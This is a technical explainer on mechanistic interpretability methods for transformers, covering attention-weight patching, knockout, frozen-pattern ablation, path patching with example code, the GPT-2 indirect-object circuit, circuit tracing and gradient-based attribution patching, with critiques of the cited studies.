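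Averaged over three trained models, the weight patch produced E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch produced D in 80.9%. Wu and colleagues chose these models because their intermediate predictions sometimes advanced one node per loop and sometimes two. They picked one head per model based on how well weight patches worked on separate graphs. They counted only pairs in which the model identified the current and next nodes correctly in both unpatched runs, which left about 3,960 of 5,120 pairs for the first model.

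They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model that they had fine-tuned on a puzzle in plain English. Ten sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob" describe the links, and the model has to name the person who holds the letter after a given number of steps. The patches covered 16 heads in the last of four loops. This table counts the answers over all 256 pairs:

| Patch | Receiving run's answer (B) | Donor's answer (D) | Predicted for a weight patch (E) | Other |
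|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weights only | 37 | 0 | 182 | 37 |
| Values only | 221 | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Whole output | 5 | 240 | 7 | 4 |
| Weights only, at 16 comparison heads | 251 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The weight patch produced E in 71.1% of the pairs and never produced the donor's answer, while the output patch produced the donor's answer in 93.8%. Weights from the wrong loop left the original answer unchanged 137 times and otherwise mostly produced unrelated names, so the timing of the patch also matters.

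Wu and colleagues also exchanged attention weights between two runs on the same prompt, one with the learned map ("steered") and one without it. Ouro had to follow eight steps after fine-tuning on only one to four. They trained the map on up to eight steps and applied it before loops 2, 3 and 4. In the small models, they exchanged the weights of all four second-layer heads at the answer position.

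| Weights | Everything else | Small models, correct | Ouro, correct out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Unsteered | 39.2% | 0 |
| Steered | Unsteered | 61.6% | 248 |
| Unsteered | Steered | 68.1% | 0 |
| Steered | Steered | 99.7% | 251 |

In the small models, the steered attention weights restored 37% of the improvement, and removing them from the steered run eliminated 52% of it, so the map must also work through other parts of the hidden state. In Ouro, the weights at the 16 chosen heads were necessary and nearly sufficient. Four controls scored zero: the steered values alone, weights from an unrelated graph, weights from loop 2, and steered weights at 16 comparison heads in the same layers.

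Despite its score of 248, the Ouro patch shows only that the result of the steered computation passes through where these late heads attend. It doesn't show that attention weights alone can carry out eight steps, because by loop 4 the steered run may already have followed most of them, and the weights may just point to the sentence that contains the answer. That sentence is also available in the receiving run, since both runs have the same prompt.

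In a third test, Wu and colleagues trained one map to advance the small model by one node and another to advance it by two. They then exchanged all the second-layer attention weights at every position between a one-step and a two-step run. Putting the two-step weights into the one-step run raised its share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised the share of one-step answers in the two-step run from 0.5% to 78.5%. In the first of the three models, the shares after the exchange were only 45.4% and 60.9%.

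Finally, they replaced the queries in a run with those from a run with a different starting point, which changes the attention weights but not the keys or values. This turned 249 of Ouro's correct answers into errors. Restoring the clean outputs of the 16 chosen heads repaired all 249, while restoring those of the comparison heads repaired none. In the small models, restoring the chosen head repaired 74.0% of the errors, compared with 0.5% for a comparison head.

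### Crossing attention with token content

A spelling mistake can change both the tokens an attention head reads from and the weight it gives each one. If someone types "porblem" for "problem", the tokenizer may split the word into several fragments. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail on misspelled prompts because of the altered tokens or the altered attention. They swapped neighbouring letters in 10% of the words of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then reran the misspelled prompts with attention scores, embeddings, or both taken from the clean prompt.

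The embeddings, which are distinct from the values V, enter before the first layer and affect every later state. While the experimenter overrides the attention scores, the embeddings cannot affect where the heads attend, so they act only through the values, the MLPs and the residual stream.

The damaged prompt usually has more tokens than the clean one, so Zhu and colleagues first had to align them. They used a standard sequence-matching routine to assign each position in the damaged prompt to a position in the clean one. Several fragments can match the same clean token. If that token has score x and the experimenter copies x to K fragments, the softmax counts it K times. Subtracting log K from each copy prevents this:

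K × exp(x − log K) = exp(x)

In the damaged runs, 12.1% of attention went to the fragments, compared with 7.9% for the same words in clean runs. Using the clean scores in the damaged runs lowered the fragments' share to 8.9% with the correction, but raised it to 14.5% without it. An uncorrected "clean attention" experiment would therefore have put more attention on the fragments than the damaged runs did.

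The table gives recovery as a percentage of the accuracy lost to the spelling mistakes, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Each condition used 100 questions.

| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost, in points | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention | −41 (−88 to −8) | −25 (−87 to 10) | −59 (−164 to −3) | −164 (−625 to −64) |
| Content | 56 (24 to 88) | 25 (−8 to 56) | −27 (−100 to 15) | 21 (−100 to 83) |
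| Both | 71 (41 to 103) | 54 (17 to 94) | 45 (9 to 79) | −50 (−300 to 18) |
| Interaction | 56 (11 to 117) | 54 (5 to 131) | 132 (56 to 280) | 93 (8 to 384) |

Restoring clean attention while leaving the content damaged clearly lowered accuracy in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Restoring both clearly helped Llama, Mistral and Gemma, recovering 45 to 71% of the lost accuracy. Only Llama and Gemma clearly show both results. The interaction is calculated as in the two-position example (for Llama, 71 − (−41) − 56 = 56), and its interval lies above zero in all four models.

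The intervals are wide because each condition has few questions and because recovery is measured as a fraction of the accuracy lost. One extra correct answer adds about 3 points of recovery for Llama and 7 for Qwen. The size of the loss is also uncertain. A patch that loses Qwen seven more correct answers has a recovery of −50% if the original loss was 14 answers, but −100% if it was 7. Clean attention lowered accuracy by about a further 14 percentage points for Llama and 23 for Qwen.

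Zhu and colleagues say the harm occurs because correctly aimed attention still retrieves the wrong tokens. A second reason may be that some early heads combine the fragments of a misspelling such as "porblem" into a word. The attention scores from the clean prompt would lack those connections, since that prompt had no fragments to combine.

The transplant itself could also do damage, for example where the alignment is poor. The condition that restores both forces the same scores and still improves three models, which is partial evidence against such damage. There is no such evidence for Qwen, which mixes ordinary attention with linear-attention layers that have no table of weights to restore.

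The content-only row is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues describe it as clean embeddings under corrupted attention, but when describing the procedure they don't say whether they held the corrupted attention scores fixed. If the model recomputed its attention from the clean embeddings, this condition also repaired much of the attention, so the interaction wouldn't cleanly separate the two factors.

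The results come from one task and one rate of spelling mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also ran the experiment on yes/no reading questions, but the mistakes lowered performance by only 4 to 10 points there, too little to calculate a stable recovery score.

### Blocking connections before the softmax

Attention knockout removes chosen connections without a donor run. The experimenter sets the score between a query and a key to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The blocked weight becomes zero, and the softmax scales up the other weights proportionally so that they sum to one.

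In the earlier table for "The nurse said", the row for "said" has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking "The" before the softmax gives 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax gives 0, 0.24 and 0.09, which sum to only 0.33. With o for the head's original output, w for the blocked weight and v for the value at the blocked position, the two outputs are

zeroed after the softmax: o − w v

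blocked before the softmax: (o − w v) / (1 − w)

The two outputs point in the same direction but differ in length. Zeroing after the softmax has the same effect as replacing the blocked value with a vector of zeros, for this query only. Knockout keeps the output a true weighted average, as it was throughout training, but amplifies the contributions of the remaining tokens, here about threefold. If a head puts 98% of its weight on one token, as in the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues, blocking that token would amplify the rest fiftyfold. A change in the prediction may therefore come from the loss of the blocked token or from the amplification of tokens that had received almost no weight.

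Knockout must leave at least one connection open in each row, usually from the token to itself, or the softmax is undefined. Zeroing after the softmax has no such restriction.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) made knockout a standard tool in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J incomplete statements of fact and blocked the last token from attending to either the subject or the words that express the relation. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time, because another layer might carry the same information. The last token depended on the relation words in earlier layers and on the subject in later ones. Together with the causal tracing results, this suggests that the model first builds up information about the subject at the subject's position and later moves it to the last token.

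A knockout that has no effect is weak evidence that the connection carried nothing. In "The nurse said that", information about "nurse" can reach "that" through "said", even if "that" can't attend to "nurse" in any layer. If the experimenter blocks only some layers, the information can also move through the same connection in another layer, as in one of the agreement models of Sharma and colleagues.

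Some experiments weaken connections instead of removing them. Zhu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by σ(−λs), where σ is the logistic function, s is the distance of the attended token's hidden state from the average hidden state, and λ is 0.5 or 0.9. They intended this to suppress attention to unusual fragments, and it reduced accuracy on the maths problems by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model needs the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. But s is never negative, so the formula as written at least halves every weight, including those on undamaged words, and does not rescale the row afterwards. A control that shrank all weights equally would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from weaker attention in general.

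### Removing a head while freezing all attention weights

When an experimenter sets one head's output to zero, later heads receive different inputs and may attend elsewhere. The drop in performance then mixes the loss of the head's own output with the effects of this redirected attention. Pattern-preserving ablation, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, excludes the redirection:

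1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force every other head to use its saved weights.

Suppose a head g in the first layer adds A_g X M_g to the residual stream, where M_g is W_V W_O, and a head k in the second layer reads the result. Leaving out normalisation and the other heads, k's output is

A_k (X + A_g X M_g) M_k

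Removing g with frozen weights deletes A_g X M_g and the term A_k A_g X M_g M_k, which is g's output passed on through k's values. The measurement excludes g's effect on A_k, because A_k keeps its saved value. In a model with MLPs, the measurement also includes g's effect on their neurons.

Olsson and colleagues point out that in an attention-only model, this ablation is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that contains the removed head, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. The equivalence fails in models with MLPs because the contributions no longer simply add up. For instance, removing a head can shift a neuron's input enough to disrupt the neuron, even if the head carried no relevant information.

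They applied the method to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. After "red car … red", an induction head at the second "red" attends to "car" and raises the logit of "car". The induction head depends on an earlier head that records at each position which token came before it. The position of "car" therefore records that "red" came before it, and the induction head's query at the second "red" can match that information.

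Freezing the weights hides the earlier head's contribution to this match. With that head removed, the induction head still uses its saved weights, so it attends to "car" and copies it. Ablating the earlier head without freezing the weights would disrupt the match and remove the copying. Comparing the two ablations shows how much of a head's effect comes from changing where later heads attend.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the model's average loss on the 500th token minus its loss on the 50th, so a more negative score means that the model gains more from a long context. In their small attention-only models, almost all of this gain appeared to come from the induction heads. Freezing the attention weights can't have produced that result, because the induction heads in these models are in the last layer and have no later heads to redirect. Earlier heads can redirect later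 ones, but freezing prevents this, so their low scores aren't evidence that the model would work as well without them.

Ablating most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how in-context learning is scored. If an ablation makes ordinary prediction worse, a long context can help with more tokens. They ran more than 50,000 ablations, but none on their largest models, so the causal evidence covers only small models. They call this evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs.

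In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) reused the design. A language model's probabilities can help predict how long people take to read each word. During training, these predictions first improve and then often get worse, at about the time specialised heads such as induction heads appear. To find out whether these heads cause the decline, Aoyama and Wilcox set one head's attention weights to zero, kept the original weights of all the others, and measured whether the predictions improved.

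In Pythia 70M after two billion training tokens, removing the more induction-like heads tended to improve the fit to one set of reading times, with a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads. This pattern wasn't consistent across five models, five training snapshots and four sets of reading times. The correlations with induction scores were mostly positive in the Pythia models and mostly negative in the GPT-2 models. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that specific heads don't explain the decline.

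They add that no correlation stays significant after correcting for multiple tests, which is hard to reconcile with their own example. For 48 independent points, a correlation of 0.7 has a p-value below 0.000001, well under the threshold of 0.00025 for 200 tests. The reversal of sign between model families is a better reason for doubt. Because the attention weights are frozen, the experiment also cannot rule out that a head affects the fit by changing where later heads attend.

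An experimenter can also replace a head's attention weights with weights that follow a written rule. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how he and his colleagues tested this in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced the scores of the previous-token head with a rule of attending only to the previous token. This recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter comes from whatever else determines where the induction head attends. Circuit tracing also freezes attention weights, to make the effects between components easier to calculate.

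### Copying attention into an untrained model

Forced weights can also guide training. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) imposed the attention weights of a pretrained image model on a new model with random parameters. The pretrained model supplies its attention weights for each image, and the new model learns everything else, including its own values. The new model came close to the accuracy the pretrained model reaches when fine-tuned on the same task. A variant trained the new model to imitate the attention weights, so that it could later run without the pretrained one. Both versions did worse than the pretrained model when the images differed in kind from those used in training.

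Li and colleagues conclude that the features learned in pretraining are not essential for good performance. However, copying the attention weights doesn't remove the influence of those features, because the pretrained model computes the weights from them. If the weights single out the animal in a photograph, for example, the new model receives the result of that recognition with every image.

The experiment also differs from patching attention weights into a trained model. The spelling experiments applied attention weights from clean text to values the model had computed from damaged text, and most models did worse. The new image model learns its values under the imposed weights from the start, so the values can adapt to those weights.

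## Isolating single paths, and estimating effects from gradients

Replacing a head's output measures its combined effect through all later heads and MLPs and the unembedding matrix. To find out which paths matter, a researcher has to change the input to one later component and leave everything else the same.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a component M sits between a sender S and a receiver R. S outputs 1 in the receiving run and 3 in the donor run. M doubles S's output, and R reads the sum of S's and M's outputs.

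| Experiment | S | M | Input to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving run, no patch | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Replace S, recompute M | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Replace S, hold M at its stored value | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Keep S, give M the value it would take after the replacement | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The total effect of S on R's input is 6. The direct effect, with M held fixed, is 2, and the indirect effect through M is 4. These add up to the total because R sums its inputs. If R multiplied its inputs instead, the direct and indirect effects would each be 4, and the total would be 16.

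Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. Direct logit attribution holds everything fixed except the final sum. Path patching measures the same kind of effect on other receivers, such as the query of a later head.

### Path patching with two caches

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for attention heads. It takes four forward passes:

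1. Run the donor prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the receiving prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the receiving prompt again with the sender's output from the donor run. Hold every other head at its output from step 2, and recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps. Record the query, key or value that the receiver computes from the result.
4. Run the receiving prompt once more, with no heads frozen. Overwrite only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one, and compare the logits with those from step 2.

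Step 3 determines what the receiver would get from the sender without passing through other heads. Its logits can't serve as the final measurement, because the frozen heads block the receiver's effect on the output. If the receiver is the final hidden state, step 3 already gives the right logits, so step 4 is unnecessary.

With HookedTransformer names, steps 3 and 4 look like this for a receiver's query:

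```python
def freeze_heads(z, hook):
    z[:] = recv_cache[hook.name]
    if hook.name == sender_name:
        z[:, :, sender] = donor_cache[hook.name][:, :, sender]
    return z

def record(q, hook):
    saved["q"] = q[:, :, receiver].clone()

def write(q, hook):
    q[:, :, receiver] = saved["q"]
    return q

all_heads = lambda name: name.endswith("attn.hook_z")
model.run_with_hooks(receiving_prompt, fwd_hooks=[
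    (all_heads, freeze_heads), (receiver_q, record)])
logits = model.run_with_hooks(receiving_prompt, fwd_hooks=[
    (receiver_q, write)])
```

Because Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, their "direct" effect includes anything that travels from sender to receiver through an MLP. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a stricter version that changes only the sender's own term in the sum that the receiver reads. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised path patching to any set of paths.

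### The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" when an opening clause has named both people. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The donor prompts had the same wording but used three unrelated names, so there was no repeated name to rule out.

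They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that directly affected what they had found in the previous one. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Receiver | Main senders | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Logits after "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers: copy the right name to the output |
| Logits after "to" | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers: lower the right name's logit |
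| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition: steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads, at the second "John" | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Keys of the induction heads, at the token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came before |

Path patching shows only that one head affects another, so Wang and colleagues worked out the heads' roles from attention weights and further tests. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they passed the hidden state at a name through a name mover's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The name ranked among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

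They then asked what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. The message could contain the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. They patched the outputs of these heads from sentences that changed one or both, and measured the logit difference:

| Repeated name in the donor | Original position | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the receiving prompt | 3.55 | −0.99 |
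| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the positions lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 in every row, while changing to the other name lowers it by only about 2. The name movers therefore depend mainly on where the repeated name is. The experiment used ordinary patching of head outputs, so it doesn't separate the path to the name movers from other paths out of the same heads.

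The full circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Replacing the rest with their averages over three-name sentences preserved 87% of the logit difference. Eight of the 26 are backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found by removing all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

The backward search misses backup heads that do nothing while the name movers work, because they have no effect to detect in the intact model. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole model differently. They found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. It also leaves out the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

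The circuit did yield a correct prediction about new prompts. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors.

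### Changing what the answer reads from one token

A path can also start at a token instead of a head. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The models gave the right answer for 99.83% of combinations of N and B that they hadn't seen in training.

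Linear probes on the states at the token for D predicted B^D almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in N / B^D. The models might therefore compute the quotient at this token and pass it to the positions that produce the answer. But many of these quantities were also easy to decode from the untrained networks, so the probes may not have found steps of a learned computation.

Darade and Thorat tested the route from the D token to the answer positions. They ran a source prompt but replaced the keys and values that the answer positions used for the D token with ones computed from a donor prompt's state at that token. They left the source's own state there in place, and all other positions still read it. Each donor differed from its source in one of the three inputs and had a different answer.

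| Donor differs in | Layers patched | Source's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Layer 1 only | 25.11% | 67.63% |
| D | All | 0.00% | 99.84% |
| N | All | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| B | All | 100.00% | 0.00% |

Only donors with a different D changed the answer. If the answer positions took N / B^D from this token, donors with a different N should have changed it too. The layer-1 patch's success rate ranged from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three models.

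Attention knockout also pointed to layer 1. Blocking the answer positions from attending to the D token in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04%. Blocking this attention in layer 1 as well reduced accuracy to 35.06%. At layer 1, the D token's hidden state has passed through only one block.

The answer positions also read N and B from their own tokens, so the patch could have no effect even if the quotient plays some part. This would happen if the model compared a quotient from the D token with what it reads from the N and B tokens, and used the latter when they conflict. The experiment does rule out that the quotient sent along this route determines the answer by itself. Darade and Thorat make no claim about how the answer positions combine the three inputs, and they don't rule out that the quotient is computed there. They also replaced keys and values together, so the results don't separate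 changes in where the answer positions attend from changes in what they read.

### Holding attention outputs at their clean values

An experimenter can also disturb the hidden states while holding one kind of component at its clean output. Any damage that disappears must have passed through that kind of component. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, used this method in Pythia-410M to compare rotating the states in layers 8 to 15 in a random direction with making them longer or shorter. Both disturbances moved the states the same Euclidean distance.

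They first ran each text normally and saved all attention outputs. Then they ran it twice with the disturbance, once with no other change and once with the saved attention outputs injected. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, was 4.107 without any disturbance.

| Disturbance | Loss | Loss with clean attention outputs | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 7.715 | 6.690 | 28.4% |
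| Magnitude | 4.787 | 4.683 | 15.2% |

Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction affects the model largely through attention, and in particular through where heads attend. The experiment doesn't establish the claim about where heads attend, because injecting an attention output restores the values along with the attention weights. Injecting only the clean attention weights would have tested whether the disturbance misdirects the heads.

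The architecture explains part of the gap between 28.4% and 15.2%. LayerNorm divides out the length of its input, so rescaling the state that enters an attention layer leaves that layer's output almost unchanged, with almost nothing to repair. Rotation affects the next attention layer immediately, while magnitude can affect attention only later, after the blocks have added new vectors of normal size to a state that is too long or too short.

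In Pythia-1.4B, the repair undid 23.8% of the directional damage and 2.0% of the magnitude damage. In OPT-1.3B, another LayerNorm model, it undid more of the magnitude damage (34.4%) than of the directional damage (27.0%), so the result doesn't hold for transformers in general. Even in Pythia-410M, more than 70% of the directional damage remained after the repair, so most of it reached the output by other routes.

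### Frozen attention in circuit tracing

In 2025, Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which produces a graph of the steps between a prompt and an output. It uses a replacement model, in which a trained substitute takes the place of the MLPs. The substitute's units, called features, are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and only a few are active at each token. The nodes of the graph are the active features, and an edge shows how much one feature contributes to the input of another.

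To calculate the edges, the method holds all attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. Suppose feature u at position j has activation a_u and writes the vector d_u, and feature v at position i reads the residual stream through the vector e_v. Leaving out the learned scale and offset of the normalisation, u's contribution to v through one head is

a_u × A_ij × (d_u W_V W_O · e_v) / (s_j s_i)

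where s_j and s_i are the stored divisors. Everything except a_u is a constant, so the contribution is linear in the activation. If the attention weight is 0.24, the remaining constants come to 0.5, and a_u is 4, then the contribution is 0.48, and doubling a_u doubles it. Without freezing, doubling a_u could also change the 0.24 and both divisors, and no single number would describe the edge.

Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the embeddings, and error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong. But the graph doesn't explain where the attention weights came from. In the indirect-object task, it could show that a head copied "Mary" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The S-inhibition heads cause that preference by changing the name movers' queries, and freezing the attention weights removes this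 effect, as it does in pattern-preserving ablation.

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers addressed this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Once the divisors are fixed, the query and key behind each score are linear functions of hidden states. If the state at the query position is a sum of vectors x_a and the state at the key position is a sum of vectors y_b, then

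score = Σ_a Σ_b (x_a W_Q) · (y_b W_K) / √d_head

with the divisors absorbed into the vectors. Each term shows how much one feature at the query position and one at the key position together raise or lower the score. With 50 features at each position, there are 2,500 terms per head. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the useful comparison is between two keys, such as the terms for "Mary" and those for "John". A pair that raises both scores equally doesn't explain the choice.

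### Attribution patching

GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 28,512 connections from a head's output to a query, key or value in a later layer. Path patching needs a separate final run for each connection. In larger models, even patching single components can require too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

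Attribution patching estimates all these effects without running the patches. Let L be the metric, for instance the logit difference, and write a_donor and a_recv for a component's values in the two runs. Patching changes the metric by

L(a_donor) − L(a_recv)

where everything before and beside the component stays as in the receiving run and everything after it is recomputed. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion around the receiving run gives

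effect ≈ (a_donor − a_recv) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a shows how much the metric would change per unit of change in each coordinate of a, starting from the receiving run.

The method takes three passes: a forward pass on the donor prompt, a forward pass on the receiving prompt, and a backward pass on the receiving prompt. The backward pass runs from the metric to the embeddings and computes the gradient for every component on the way, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. He estimates a 30,000-fold speedup for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

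The estimate for a layer's attention output is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates for components in different layers can't be added this way, because the later component's estimate may already include the earlier component's effect.

For a single attention weight, Nanda suggests a version that needs no donor. Multiplying the weight by its gradient and reversing the sign estimates the effect of setting it to zero after the softmax. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every attention weight in the model. A head's output is exactly linear in its attention weights, so errors can only come from later layers. But without a second prompt as a control, a high score may reflect something as general as predicting that some name comes next.

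### When the gradient is zero

Suppose the metric is max(0, h) and a patch moves h from −1 to 2. The metric rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But the gradient at h = −1 is 0, so the gradient estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. If the patch instead moves h from 2 to −1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −3, while the true effect is −2.

The method of integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along the line between the two values. From −1 to 2, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2. If the average covers the whole line, the estimate is exact for smooth functions and for functions with kinks like this one. In practice, a program samples a few points. With five evenly spaced points, at −0.7, −0.1, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the estimate is 1.8.

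The same problem occurs in attention, where the softmax is nearly flat if one weight is close to 1, so a gradient estimate can make an essential query look irrelevant. If a head attends to only two tokens and their scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.9997, and the gradient of this weight with respect to its score is 0.0003. A patched query that lowers the score difference by 10 reduces the weight to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003.

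### AtP\*: recomputing the softmax and blocking gradients

Kramár and colleagues found many such cases among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. In their improved method, AtP\*, they compute the attention weights that the donor's query or key would produce and use a gradient only for what follows:

effect ≈ (A_patched − A_recv) · ∂L/∂A

In the example, this uses the true drop of 0.88 in the attention weight. Doing it for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

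Estimates also fail when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To find such neurons, AtP\* runs one backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking a layer that carries much of the indirect effect reveals the direct effect. AtP\* then averages the absolute values of the estimates.

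Cancellation explains some of the errors this corrected, but perhaps not all. Kramár and colleagues report the ratio of direct to total effect for the three most serious misses. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect. Two indirect routes may have cancelled in that case.

Researchers use the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching these components reveals any whose effects were overestimated. Underestimates are more serious because they can go unnoticed if the components are never patched. To limit this risk, researchers also patch random groups of the remaining components. If groups that contain a certain component have about the same effect as groups that don't, that component probably has little effect of its own. This assumes that the effects of components roughly add up.

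In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than any gradient-free method tested. AtP\* usually found the remaining ones sooner. Its extra backward passes helped less when effects were averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to be specific to one pair. For that setting, the AtP\* paper recommends only the softmax correction for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

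These tests measure how well the estimates rank the components, not how close they are to the true effects. Most used corrupted states written into a clean run. When clean states were written into a corrupted run instead, AtP\* did notably worse on the indirect-object task, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation.

### Scoring every connection

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies the same approximation to connections. The change that a sender makes to the residual stream is the difference between its donor and receiving outputs. Multiplying this by the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input gives

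effect ≈ (out_donor − out_recv) · ∂L/∂in

Here "in" is the receiver's input from the residual stream, treated as a separate copy that no other component reads. The difference depends only on the sender and the gradient only on the receiver, so one matrix multiplication scores all pairs. Scoring the 28,512 connections in GPT-2 small therefore takes no more model runs than scoring its 144 heads. For a large model with many neurons, the multiplication becomes the largest part of the computation.

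Nanda tried this on the indirect-object sentences and recovered some of the main connections, including those from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. Scoring individual connections also makes cancellation less of a problem, because positive and negative routes get separate scores. Kramár and colleagues therefore leave out the repeated backward passes when they adapt AtP\* to edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the name EAP for scores of whole components rather than single connections.

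EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library for finding circuits, describes these points as lying on a straight line between the two activations, while *Beyond Patching* (2026) places them on a line between the input embeddings. Interpolating the embeddings changes every component at once, each along its own curved path, so the average is no longer guaranteed to give the exact effect of a patch.

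Suppose an embedding x moves from 0 to 1, a component computes h = x², and the metric is h². Patching h from 0 to 1 changes the metric by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h = 2x², which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of x, so the estimate is 2/3. This is much closer to the true effect than the estimate from the gradient at x = 0, which is 0. Interpolating h itself would give exactly 1 but would require separate runs for each component, whereas interpolating the embeddings scores all edges with one forward and one backward pass per point.

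The average is essential for some metrics. *Beyond Patching* notes that researchers often judge a circuit by the KL divergence between its output and the clean model's, so it makes sense to use the same measure for attribution. But at the clean run this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero, and plain EAP computed there would give every connection a score of zero.

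*RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output score among the inputs of each layer. It reports closer agreement with activation patching while using about as much compute as plain attribution patching. Benchmarks for circuit-finding methods test the circuits found using these scores, so a good result doesn't show that each score is accurate.

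### Why estimates fail for whole hidden states

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching in GPT-2 small and found that the estimates were good for head outputs and most MLP outputs, but bad for the residual stream. A head's output is usually a small part of the hidden state, so replacing it is a small change, while replacing the whole state at a position can change its direction completely.

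Normalisation causes much of the error. Take a simplified version that scales a vector x to length 1. Let the receiving state be (1, 0) and the donor state (0, 1). The normalised donor state is (0, 1). Near (1, 0), moving along the first coordinate changes only the length, which normalisation removes, so the gradient ignores that coordinate. The linear estimate of the new output is

(1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

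It includes the donor's direction but also keeps the receiving state's direction, which the patch removes. This affects even patches near the end of the network, where Nanda had expected good estimates because little follows the last block except normalisation and the unembedding.

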